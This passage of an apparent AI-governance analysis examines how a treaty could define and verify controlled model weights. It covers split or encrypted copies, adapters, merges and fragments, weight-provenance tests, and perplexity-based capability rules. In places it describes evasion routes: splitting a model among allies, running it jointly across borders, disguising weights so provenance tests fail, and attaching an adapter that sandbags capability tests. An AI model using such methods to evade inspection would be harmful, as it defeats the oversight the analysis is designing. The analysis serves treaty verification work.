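This differs from *Mircom*, where pieces that were useless on their own counted, because of what the recipient can get next. Someone downloading a film from a swarm can fetch the missing pieces at any time. The holder of an encrypted file cannot read it until someone supplies the key, and the law controls the supply of the key. If a model is split by secret sharing, two of its shares resemble the encrypted file if the owner keeps the others, and the pieces in the swarm if the others are available.

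The encrypted-transfer rule is much less suitable for a ceiling or a duty to destroy. A state that had promised to destroy Corvus could delete every readable copy and still have an encrypted one on a foreign server. An inspector cannot prove that nobody kept a copy of the key.

### When three states each hold a third

Most of these precedents were written for individuals or companies under one government, or for states with separate arsenals. The table shows how they would apply, by analogy, if three states each had a third of Corvus, and if one state had half and could not get the rest.

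| Rule | Three states with a third each | Half of Corvus, the rest out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| START I: one part stands for the whole | Only the state with the designated part has Corvus | Depends on whether the half includes that part |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: parts count separately | Each state has a covered object | Covered, unless it serves a permitted purpose |
| WHO: at most 20 percent | Each state is over the limit, but six states with a sixth each would not be | Over the limit |
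| US variola law: over 85 percent, or able to cause the disease | No state has Corvus | Covered only if it still has the dangerous ability |
| Machinegun clause: a set under one person's control | No state has Corvus, unless one controls all three parts | Covered only if it makes a working model |
| File-sharing cases: knowing joint supply | All three supply Corvus if they offer one another their parts | Not covered |

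Copying makes the shared case more serious for models than for missiles. Three states that each hold a third of a missile can assemble only one missile between them, but three states that each hold a third of Corvus can exchange copies until each has the complete model.

This matters for a ceiling on the number of models. Suppose each state may have 20 models, and three allies split each of 60 models into thirds and keep one third each. If a third of a model counted as a third, each ally would have 20 and be at the limit. After one exchange of files, each would have all 60. A ceiling is safe only if each ally's count includes every model it could complete with the others' help, so all 60 would be counted three times, once for each ally.

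A treaty could instead let the three states keep their parts but forbid them to assemble the model. This would help, because a state that broke the ban could not claim to have misunderstood it. But the other parties would have very little time to react to a breach. A state would need the other two thirds of the model, or 667 GB, which takes about an hour and a half to transfer at one gigabit per second. Rebuilding smallpox takes months of laboratory work, yet WHO banned it and also capped each laboratory's share and controlled who could pass pieces to whom.

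The three states might not need to assemble the model to use it. With pipeline parallelism, each could run its own third of the layers without any weight files crossing a border. If each hop between countries took a tenth of a second, one conversation would get only about three tokens per second, but the states could run thousands of conversations at once. A duty not to assemble the model would therefore have to cover running it jointly as well.

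The Chemical Weapons Convention could help to assign responsibility among states. Under Article I, in the text on Likumi.lv, a state must destroy the chemical weapons that it "owns or possesses" and any in a place under its jurisdiction or control. If an AI treaty applied the same rule to weights, a government that owned files on a foreign server would share the duty with the server's host country, and neither could avoid it by citing the other's responsibility. Article I also makes a state responsible for weapons it abandoned on another state's territory. If the AI treaty set a ceiling, it would also need to specify that a set of files declared by two states counts only once.

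The law of state responsibility has a counterpart to the file-sharing idea. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state is responsible for knowingly helping another to commit a breach if the act would also be a breach had the helper committed it. A state that sent its third to a neighbour, knowing that the neighbour planned to complete Corvus, would be responsible if both had accepted the treaty. But it is much harder to prove what a government knew than to prove that someone installed BitTorrent.

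Alliances are likely to be the hardest point to negotiate. In START I, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to transfer missiles limited by the treaty to other states, but exempted "patterns of cooperation", according to the text from the Federation of American Scientists. The United States was supplying submarine-launched missiles to Britain at the time. States that already train or run models together would probably ask for the same exemption, which would allow three states that each hold a third of a model's weights to exchange copies until each has the whole model.

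Dividing a controlled thing offers more protection when the holders distrust one another. If the United States, China and a neutral country each held one share of an encrypted model's key, and all three shares were necessary, no two of them could decrypt the model without the third. Each government's own interest would then support the duty not to assemble the key, at least until two of them stole or bought the missing share.

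## Can an inspector tell which model an adapter, merge or fragment came from?

The American smallpox law covers derivatives of the virus. A treaty that covered derivatives of Corvus in the same way would need evidence of where a set of weights came from. Labels and records can supply some of that evidence. The rest has to come from the files, and how much an inspector can learn from them depends on what someone has done to the model.

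### Exact copies

A hash is a short number that software calculates from every byte of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any size. Two files practically never have the same hash unless they are identical. An inspector with the hashes of Corvus's hundred files could therefore recognise an exact copy of any of them without having Corvus.

Any change to a file changes its hash, even if the model works exactly as before. If the owner saves Corvus as twenty files instead of a hundred, all twenty hashes are new. Hashing each matrix separately would solve that problem, but those hashes would still change if the model were converted to another format. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe one such format, which is popular for running models on ordinary computers. Converting a Llama-type model to it reorders some rows in the attention layers and usually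 rounds the weights. They reversed the reordering in a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B and compared a sample of its weights with the original's. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the copy scored 0.998 and an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003, whereas hashes would have shown only that both differed from the original.

### Comparing weights, activity and outputs

That score is the cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

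similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

Cosine similarity scores two lists of weights by multiplying them entry by entry, adding the products, and dividing by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose four of Corvus's weights are (3, −1, 2, −4). A lightly fine-tuned copy with (3, −1, 3, −4) scores 0.99 against them, while an unrelated model with (1, 4, −2, −1) scores −0.04. HuRef, an early method of this kind that Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, relied on the finding that fine-tuning barely changes the direction of a base model's weights.

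*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used the order of a model's units instead. Each feed-forward layer has thousands of units. Their order depends on the random numbers from which training started, and fine-tuning normally preserves it. The test pairs every unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other. Each unit pairs with the one in the same position if one model descends from the other, but the pairing is random if the two were trained separately. The test then calculates a p-value, the probability that separately trained models would produce a pairing at least this orderly.

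The researchers tried the test on 21 public models with the same 7-billion-parameter design, which make 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of what its base had received. Two models that the researchers trained on the same data from different random starting points did not match, so similar training alone doesn't produce a match.

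A match does not show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. If Corvus's developer had published an early checkpoint, anyone could lawfully fine-tune it, and the result would match Corvus, which could lead to a false accusation. *Witness Overlap* (2026) describes a way to tell ancestors from descendants using other models from the same family. The method correctly identified the parent in all 37 parent-and-child pairs from three families, even after the researchers had rounded every model to 8 bits.

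Other tests compare activity, the numbers that pass between layers while a model runs. REEF, published in 2024, feeds two models the same inputs and measures how similar their internal responses are. Bin Adil and Aamir say it has the strongest published resistance to changes in a model, but the inspector has to run both models and record their activity. Zhu and colleagues' test also has a version that uses activity, and that version works on models with different designs.

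If a state lets inspectors send prompts to a model but not see its weights, they can compare only outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) sent models random prompts and recorded the first token of each answer. They checked whether the suspect's tokens matched those of its supposed parent more often than those of unrelated control models. Suppose a suspect matches Corvus, its supposed parent, on 40 percent of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 30 percent. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 trials.

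On more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the true relationships, and 90 to 95 percent of the parents it identified were correct. That is useful for deciding where to look further, but up to one in ten identifications was wrong. Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four, picked at random, fewer than 10 percent of the matches were correct in the more varied of the two collections. Sending more prompts found more true relationships but also more false ones, because the test began to match unrelated models that happened to behave alike. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, 1/250 of Corvus's size.

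| Evidence | What the inspector needs from the suspect model | What the inspector needs from Corvus |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The exact file | A list of hashes |
| Weights | Some or all of the weights | The corresponding weights |
| Activity | A running copy whose internal numbers are visible | The same |
| Outputs | Answers to prompts | Answers to the same prompts, and control models |

*Stemma* (2026) describes a newer output test that also needs the probabilities the source model gives to each possible next token, but still needs only text answers from the suspect model. An inspectorate with full access to Corvus could use it to check whether an online service in another country was running Corvus.

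Someone who disguises a model can defeat many of these tests, including some that researchers had thought robust, so a failure to match is much weaker evidence than a match.

Even a match may not settle a dispute. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7 on this measure, according to Bin Adil and Aamir, so the figure was suspicious. Huawei denied copying, the group's analysis disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could repeat the calculation. Treaty inspectors could do such calculations, but the treaty's parties would have to agree on the test and the normal range for unrelated models before anyone was accused.

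### An adapter by itself

The dimensions of an adapter's matrices rule out most candidate base models but don't distinguish between models of the same shape, such as Corvus and its early checkpoint.

Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, addressed that problem with seven versions of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. All seven had the same dimensions. Adapters trained for the same task tended to point the same way if they were trained on the same version, and in almost unrelated directions if they were trained on different versions. To identify an unknown adapter's base, the researchers trained reference adapters on each candidate and chose the candidate whose references were, on average, most similar to the unknown adapter. The method worked reliably on the tasks they tried, and it didn't require running any base model with the unknown adapter.

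An inspector would need to know roughly what the adapter was for and have access to every candidate base model to train the references. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test for adapters to large language models. The method also cannot work on the smallest adapters. The adapter that improved a Qwen model's maths scores has only 13 numbers, too few to form a recognisable direction, and someone who found the 26-byte file might not realise it was an adapter.

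A cruder approach is to apply the adapter to each candidate model and see which one it improves. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, found a public adapter listed for Llama 3.1 that someone had trained on Llama 3. It loaded on Llama 3.1 without an error but changed the model's behaviour in a meaningless way. A merge of four adapters that included this one lost about 22 percentage points on a grade-school maths test, compared with about 9 for a merge of four sound adapters. Poor results on one base model are therefore some evidence that the adapter was trained on another. To try this with Corvus, inspectors would have to run it, presumably at its holder's site.

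Inspectors may find it easier to establish what an adapter does than where it came from. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) trained a program to predict an adapter's properties and performance from its weights, without the base model or the training data. Inspectors could use a similar program to choose which adapters to test. But they would have to train it on adapters whose purpose is already known, and they would have few examples of weapons adapters.

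### A merged model

Similarity tests can still detect a merged model's resemblance to each parent after averaging. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared several tests, including REEF, on the Japanese maths model that Akiba and colleagues merged from three parents, and found that it still resembled all three. This is limited evidence that the tests can identify parents, because all three were fine-tuned from one base, and another model from that family might well have matched without contributing to the merge.

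Finding each parent's share takes a different calculation. The earlier example had a base with four weights of 10, a maths model with (14, 10, 16, 11) and a code model with (10, 18, 8, 9). Their average is (12, 14, 12, 10). An inspector who has all four models subtracts the base from the merged model, which leaves (2, 4, 2, 0), and looks for shares s and t that satisfy

(2, 4, 2, 0) = s × (4, 0, 6, 1) + t × (0, 8, −2, −1)

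The first number gives s = ½ and the second gives t = ½. The other two confirm the answer, since 3 − 1 = 2 and ½ − ½ = 0.

Bin Adil and Aamir estimate each parent model's share of a merge from about half a million sampled weights for each type of matrix. They tested the method on merges whose makers had published the recipe. In one merge of three models, the published shares were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the estimates were 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. In another, the parents' shares varied from layer to layer, and the estimates for the attention layers followed the published curve almost exactly.

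The method can only estimate shares for parents on the inspector's list. When the list included a model's grandparents but not its true parent, the calculation gave one grandparent a share of 0.44, though the software did not label the model a merge. The software also did not label the three-parent merge as one, despite accurate estimates, because two of the parents were nearly identical. If someone blended Corvus with a secret model, the inspector's list would also be missing a parent. The inspector could probably still establish that Corvus was in the blend, but not how much of it. The earlier blend of 90 percent checkpoint and 10 percent Corvus would be easier, provided the inspector had both parents.

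An inspector can also place same-family merges in order of descent. With one related model for comparison, the method in *Witness Overlap* put the common ancestor before the merged model about 96 to 97 percent of the time, but it does not identify the merged model's parents. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, called recovering several parents a largely unexplored problem. Progress since then covers merges made by averaging and closely related methods. Bin Adil and Aamir's software rejects models made by stacking layers, so it could not handle the merge of two separately trained models in the third hard case.

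### One layer, or what pruning leaves

One layer can be enough for a match. Meta made its Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters by pruning Llama 3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and could tell which layers Meta had kept. Pruning had also cut each feed-forward layer from 14,336 units to 8,192, and in the layer they examined, the remaining units came from throughout the original layer. They found shared parts in models of different designs too. For example, StripedHyena-7B has some of the same attention matrices as Mistral-7B.

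These results suggest that a single storage file from Corvus, holding about one layer, would be recognisable. Zhu and colleagues counted two layers as matching if the test gave a value below 1 in 10,000. Comparing one file with all hundred layers of Corvus at that threshold would produce a false match about 1 percent of the time. But they worked with complete models, and there seems to be no published test on a single file. The weights-only version of the test should still work, because it needs just one matrix from each model. An encrypted file or a secret share would not match any layer.

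Mixture-of-experts models may be the easiest pruned models to trace. Lasby and colleagues' method deletes experts without retraining the others, so the remaining ones are exact copies of the originals. An inspector could identify them by hashing each expert separately, unless someone had changed the format or precision. For ordinary pruned models, *SELF* (2025) describes another test based on weights and reports trying it on Qwen and Llama models after pruning, rounding and fine-tuning.

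Available software lags behind these experiments. Bin Adil and Aamir's program reported no match between SOLAR-10.7B and its known parent because SOLAR-10.7B has 48 layers and the parent has 32.

### Millions of poorly labelled models

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reported rebuilding a family tree of more than 500 models from their weights. By July 2026, Hugging Face had about 2.9 million models. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30 percent of the models on Hugging Face had a parent listed. Some of the others are originals with no parent, but the listings don't show which ones.

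No one has a firm total for adapters or merges. Laufer and colleagues found that merges were much rarer than fine-tuned models, adapters or quantized copies, but they could count only the links that developers had declared. Horwitz and colleagues mapped 63,000 of the better-documented models and found that adapters made up about half of the models derived from an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, but the great majority of those derived from newer models such as Llama 3. Merging was about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models.

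It is also unclear how often a stated parent is wrong. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96 percent had at least one important field missing or incorrect, but that field was not necessarily the parent. Aharon and colleagues randomly sampled 80 public adapters and found that 66 percent of those that loaded were made for a different base from the one under test. Many of these may work well on their own base, so the figure does not measure how often labels are false. Mistakes like the one with the Llama 3 adapter do occur, and developers have no strong reason to correct them.

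Software could check much of this without trusting the labels. Bin Adil and Aamir's program reads 100 to 300 MB of a typical 15 GB model and takes about two minutes. At that rate, one machine would need 11 years to scan all 2.9 million models, and a hundred machines about six weeks.

False matches would be a bigger obstacle than time. The program identified the right parent for all 13 real models with documented parents, and it made no false match in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. But a program that falsely matched 1 percent of unrelated models would still have about a one-in-three chance of making no false match in 107 comparisons. If 1 percent of 2.9 million models falsely matched Corvus, inspectors would have to clear 29,000 models. A scan could narrow the search, but a treaty should not count a match as proof of a breach.

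### Which definitions an inspector could apply

Most of these tests need something to compare with, and Corvus's developer would be reluctant to give inspectors a copy of the model. A compressed sample of the weights, which couldn't be used to run the model, might be enough. Bin Adil and Aamir's program stores a sample of about 1.5 MB for each model, and a state could deposit a similar one when it declares Corvus. Inspectors would have to choose the positions to sample and take the numbers from the real weights themselves, because otherwise a state could deposit a sample from something else.

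| What the treaty covers | What an inspector needs to apply it |
|---|---|
| Exact copies of declared files | The files and a list of hashes |
| Anything made from Corvus's weights, including a single layer | The weights and a sample or copy of Corvus |
| More than a set fraction of Corvus's weights | The same, to count the matching layers |
| Merges with more than a set share of Corvus | The merged weights and those of every likely parent |
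| Adapters for Corvus | The adapter and access to Corvus, though the tests are unproven for language models |
| Models above a training compute threshold | The developer's records |
| Models distilled from Corvus | The developer's records |
| Adapters designed for a forbidden purpose | The developer's records |

Weights do not show how much compute went into them. The records for a merged or repeatedly fine-tuned model may have to cover many ancestors, since Laufer and colleagues found family trees nearly 40 generations deep. The weights can still expose some false records, such as a state's report that it trained a model from scratch when the model matches Corvus.

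Distillation leaves no such contradiction because a distilled model has its own weights. Comparing them with Corvus's weights reveals nothing, even when Corvus generated all the training text. Similar outputs might raise suspicion, but they would not show where the similarity came from.

Inspecting files is not enough to apply a definition that depends on other files the inspector has not seen. If a treaty covers a third of Corvus only when the holder can obtain the other two thirds, the inspector can confirm that the third is genuine but cannot rule out that an ally of the holder has the rest. The inspector also cannot tell whether an encrypted terabyte contains Corvus unless the owner supplies the key, or whether a state that has deleted every declared copy has kept an undeclared one.

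## Which treaty wording would cover the hard cases?

Published proposals for AI treaties mostly limit training and chips. Few deal with weights as objects, so a drafter who wants to control adapters, merges or fragments has little wording to borrow.

### What the published drafts define

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) bans new training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23, and it requires approval for any run above 10^22. The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", which includes training an adapter. But the billion-token adapter for Corvus takes only 4×10^21 operations, so anyone who had Corvus could train it without telling the authorities. The developer could train on 2.5 billion tokens before needing approval and 25 billion before reaching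 the ban. The draft also doesn't say whether successive runs add up, so someone might split a long run into several short ones to stay under the limits.

The draft lets a technical body test models that come from declared training. These tests would probably not cover a merge made by plain averaging, because averaging involves no training. An evolutionary search for the best mixing proportions might count as training, since the definition includes "other search/learning methods".

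The draft places few controls on a model's files once the model exists. It controls transfers of chips and chip-making equipment but has no equivalent rule for weights, and it does not define a model, an adapter, a merge or a fragment. Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people from using models whose weights are already public, but feasible to stop large modifications. This leaves open whether small modifications, which include most adapters, can be stopped. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as an example of such an agreement, so these gaps may be left for later negotiators to fill. *Article II* of a sister draft, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It*, has much the same opening definitions.

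*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on developing, transferring, possessing or using any AI system above 10^24 operations. A ban on possession especially needs a clear definition of the object, yet the draft's nine definitions do not include "model" or "weights". It defines AI as any of six things "together or separately". The Chemical Weapons Convention uses that phrase for the parts of a weapon, but Miotti's six things are alternative descriptions of AI, such as a system that learns from experience. One of Corvus's hundred weight files probably fits none of them.

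Both drafts set a much lower threshold than our imagined treaty. Miotti's draft would ban the public model in the second hard case outright, because that model took 5×10^25 operations to train. But the same difficulty would arise with an adapter for a public model that took 5×10^23 operations, so lowering the threshold only changes which models the problem affects.

### Six possible definitions

The following wordings are illustrative and aren't quoted from any draft. In each, a covered model is a complete model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A merged model is treated as having the training compute of its largest parent, except under the fourth definition.

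1. Complete weights: "A covered object is a complete set of weights for a covered model."
2. Any part: "A covered object is any weight or group of weights that belongs to a covered model, in whatever form a person stores it."
3. Descent: "A covered object is a covered model, or any weights that a person derives from one by copying, dividing, training or combining. This includes an adapter trained on it."
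4. Summed compute: "A covered object is any set of weights whose lineage contains training runs of more than 10^26 operations in total. Each run counts once, and an adapter's lineage includes its base model."
5. Tested capability: "A covered object is any set of weights that reaches the level of dangerous capability in the technical annex when inspectors assemble and test it as the annex requires."
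6. Assembly: "A covered object is any set of parts under one party's control, wherever it keeps them, from which it could restore a covered model with less than 10^24 operations of further training."

| Hard case | Complete weights | Any part | Descent | Summed compute | Tested capability | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter for Corvus | No | No | Yes | Yes | Only together with Corvus | Only together with Corvus |
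| Adapter for the public model | No | No | No | No | With its base, if the pair reaches the level | No |
| Merge of two uncovered models | No | No | No | Yes | If it reaches the level | No |
| Hundred files in three states | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as a full set | Only if one state controls them all |
| Half of Corvus | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it reaches the level | If that much training would restore it |
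| Shared image encoder | No | Yes | Only if it was trained with Corvus | Only if it was trained with Corvus | No | No |

### Why the answers differ

A treaty would ideally cover the hundred files and leave out the image encoder. It would cover the other four objects if they gave someone a dangerous ability that the person lacked. None of the six definitions does all of this.

The complete-weights rule correctly excludes the encoder, but only because it covers nothing in the table. The any-part rule covers the hundred files, but it also covers every program that uses the encoder. Because the numbers in the Corvus adapter were never part of Corvus, the any-part rule doesn't cover the adapter until someone adds those numbers to the model and saves the result.

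The descent and summed-compute rules give different results only for the merged model. The descent rule doesn't cover it because neither parent is a covered model, while the summed-compute rule does because the parents' separate training runs add up to 1.2×10^26 operations. Both rules cover the limerick adapter for Corvus as well as the dangerous one. Whether either rule covers the encoder depends on who trained it.

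Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest two corrections that would make compute totals better reflect a model's ability. They would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, because gains in general performance become statistically significant at about that point. They also recommend assuming that the developer of a model that learns from an existing one, such as a distilled model, saved up to ten times the compute. A distilled model trained with 2×10^25 operations could then count as 2×10^26 and be covered. Neither correction would cover the adapter for the public model, which adds less than 0.01 percent to its base's compute and so falls far below the 15 percent cutoff.

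Only the capability rule can cover that adapter, because the danger comes from what the adapter and the public model can do together. The public model isn't a covered model, and neither it nor the adapter contains any part of one.

The hundred files divide the definitions differently. Three of the rules cover each file wherever it is. The capability and assembly rules depend on what someone can put together, so they cover nothing if three states each hold a third of the files and none controls the other two thirds. Widening "control" to include parts that an ally has agreed to supply would cover an alliance, but not three states that had no agreement and could quickly make one.

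Whether the assembly rule covers half of Corvus depends on how much repair the rule allows. With 10^24 operations, someone could retrain half of a dense Corvus on about 330 billion tokens, 3.5 times as many as Minitron's developers used. It is unknown whether that would restore a model of Corvus's size. The rule could allow as much repair as a party can do undetected. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster their draft leaves unmonitored, would take two years to perform 10^24 operations.

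Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, face a similar choice about which uses of compute a limit on AI development should cover. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities and that experts can apply without much disagreement, and they would rather cover too much than too little. The any-part and descent rules do well by those standards. But Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which is reasonable because they want to slow progress that needs a great deal of compute. The same exemption would be a mistake in a treaty on transfers, because the adapters and merges that cause trouble may take almost no compute to make.

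### What a capability rule would measure

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do. They set the limits by compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. This problem is much smaller for a rule about transfers, because the model already exists and inspectors can test it.

They still need to decide what to measure. In late November 2026, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

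perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had given four tokens equal probability each time. A lower perplexity is better. The exponent in the formula is called the loss, and developers often report that number instead.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed the measure as a basis for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards, and published the company's own figures. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards required before anyone passes each limit. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they did not propose a first limit, an inspector or a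 penalty.

Perplexity has two advantages over training compute. An inspector can measure perplexity by running the model, but must get training compute from the developer's records. Perplexity also reflects better training methods, which a compute threshold misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who similarly said that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

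Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcoming the data but pointing out that the loss comes from pre-training and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's three objections: the measure misses gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the figure by changing how they train or test, and a limit might push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

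The figures in that article support the first objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A minimum allowed loss between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

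This weakness matters especially for adapters. In the Thinking Machines experiments, a rank-1 adapter learned as much from reinforcement learning on maths problems as full fine-tuning did, so a small file may hold much of the improvement that perplexity doesn't detect. If the treaty measured only the base model, adding such an adapter would not change the result.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among public reasoning models whose base models had equal perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as the best public scores, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models. If it does, a limit on perplexity alone could at most halve the speed of progress.

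A perplexity rule has a more basic problem with the hard cases, because an adapter has no perplexity of its own. Its matrices change another model's calculations and do not predict text by themselves. A single layer, most weight files and a secret share also have no perplexity of their own. A perplexity rule, like any other capability rule, must therefore specify which base model inspectors will add to an adapter, or which other parts they will add to a fragment. Otherwise, the sender of an adapter can truthfully report that there is nothing to measure.

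Once inspectors have a complete working model, they also have to choose the text to test it on. An adapter trained on toxicology papers might greatly improve predictions of other toxicology papers and slightly worsen predictions of news stories. A model reduced to half its experts, chosen for coding, might predict general text badly and still write excellent code. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so their figures can't be compared directly. Using the same secret test passages for every model would solve that, and measuring loss per byte instead of per token would allow comparisons between models that divide text into tokens differently.

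Under a treaty, a state that wants to send a model abroad wants it to score badly, unlike a company advertising its model. The state could add an adapter that spoils the model's predictions and tell the recipient how to remove it. Tests of whether a model can do dangerous tasks have the same problem, although inspectors can reduce it by fine-tuning the model first.

Tests also need a fixed limit on the compute a model can use to answer. Pistillo and Villalobos report that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on answers can usually substitute for using about 100 times more in training. The public model and its adapter might fail a quick test but pass one that allows hundreds of attempts. Perplexity would also fail to detect this, because it measures predictions one token at a time.

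Perplexity could still be useful as a warning sign. A complete model that predicts text much better than expected from its declared training compute deserves a closer look. Whether the treaty covers an adapter or a fragment should depend on tests of dangerous tasks, with the base model and other test conditions specified.

### A definition in layers

Since each rule fails on different cases, a treaty could combine them. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that existing definitions of a model mostly describe either an artifact, such as the weights that training produces, or a representation of something in the world. A transfer treaty should start with the artifact, because that is what someone can send. It can then use capability to help determine which artifacts matter. The clauses below are again illustrative, and their numbers are placeholders.

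- Core: "A model is a set of weights that, with its architecture, turns inputs into outputs. It is a covered model if the training runs in its lineage, each counted once, used more than 10^26 operations, or if it reaches the capability level in the technical annex. Encrypting it, lowering its precision or changing its file format does not alter its status."
- Assembly and control: "A party holds a covered model if it owns, controls or has arranged to obtain parts from which it could restore that model with less than 10^24 operations of training. A decryption key is a part. No party shall divide a covered model to avoid its obligations."
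- Adapters: "An adapter for a covered model has the status of that model. Any other adapter is a covered object if it raises its stated base, or another base that inspectors name, to the capability level in the technical annex."
- Minimum share: "A part is exempt if it has a limited function of its own and contains less than 0.1 percent of a covered model's weights. All parts of that model that the same recipient has ever received count together."
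- Technical annex: "The annex sets the tests, the capability level, and the limits on repair and minimum share. The technical body may amend it under the urgent procedure."

The ban on dividing a model borrows from Scher and colleagues' rule for chips, under which parties may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign" them to avoid the limits. The ban requires evidence of motive, since developers also split models for ordinary storage. The rest of the assembly clause requires no such evidence, so enforcement would rely mostly on it.

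The adapter clause lets inspectors choose the base model because the sender might name a weak one, and the adapter may also work on others. Inspectors could not try every public model, but they could test the adapter on the strongest model with matching dimensions.

The minimum share has to be measured against Corvus, not against the program that receives the part. An encoder with 400 million parameters is 0.04 percent of Corvus but might be nearly all of a photograph sorter. One of Corvus's hundred files is 1 percent of the model, which is too large to be exempt. Because someone could cut Corvus into more than a thousand pieces, each below 0.1 percent, the clause adds up everything a recipient has received and requires the part to have a limited function. A blend containing a little of Corvus would not qualify either, since a recipient may be able to undo the blending.

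These clauses would cover both adapters where they matter, the merge of two separately trained models, and any half of Corvus that still worked or could be repaired within the limit. They would not cover the encoder. The limerick adapter would still be covered because it is for Corvus. The clauses would also not cover three states that each held a third of Corvus and had no arrangement to share their parts.

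### Changing the annex quickly

Tests of dangerous capability and estimates of how much training could repair a model will go out of date faster than governments can ratify amendments. Miotti's draft requires at least one conference a year to review the thresholds. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their proposed technical body immediately change compute thresholds, the permitted cluster size and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. These changes expire after 30 days unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, approves them. Scher and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention also makes technical changes easier than amendments to its main text.

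An urgent procedure suits chips better than weights. If the council doesn't approve a lower limit on chip clusters, owners can return to the old limit, and the council can still lower it later. But if the council doesn't approve a new rule on adapters, a state can send its adapters abroad on day 31, and a later vote can't retrieve the copies. A treaty could extend an urgent restriction on transfers until the council votes to end it. Governments would probably resist this, because either member of a two-member council could then keep an official's emergency rule in force indefinitely. A fixed extension of perhaps six months might be easier to accept.

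The core and assembly clauses belong in the main text, and the numbers and tests belong in the annex. If an official could redefine "model" at short notice by amending the annex, a state would not know what it was agreeing to when it signed.

### One definition or one for each duty

The transfer rule could also cover parts of a model, even if the declaration rule covers only what a party can assemble. In the unsolved case of the three states, a state with a third of Corvus might not hold a covered model, but somebody must have sent it that third.

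Each duty should arguably have its own definition, because a mistake in each would do different harm. A declaration rule that covers too much makes states fill in forms for harmless files, while under a transfer rule that covers too little, one mistake can put Corvus permanently out of reach. Scher and colleagues already vary their thresholds by duty, with a lower one for monitoring a training run than for banning it. The table illustrates one possible arrangement.

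| Duty | What it could cover | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on numbers | Distinct covered models that a party holds or can assemble | Extra copies and a thousand adapters on one server do not make a thousand models |
| Declaration | The same models, their locations and parts, and a grouped list of covered adapters | Inspectors need to know what to look for |
| Transfer | Any part of a covered model above the minimum share, any key to one, and any covered adapter | A recipient may already have the rest |
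| Destruction | Every copy, checkpoint, fragment, adapter and key belonging to the model | A forgotten part could help someone rebuild it |

Scher and colleagues' rules on destroying chips offer a useful precedent for deleting weights. Broken chips still count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction, and nobody may salvage parts from them without permission. A similar rule for weights would keep damaged and incomplete copies covered until inspectors had certified their deletion. The owner would have to show that a fragment was gone, so inspectors would not have to show that it was useful.

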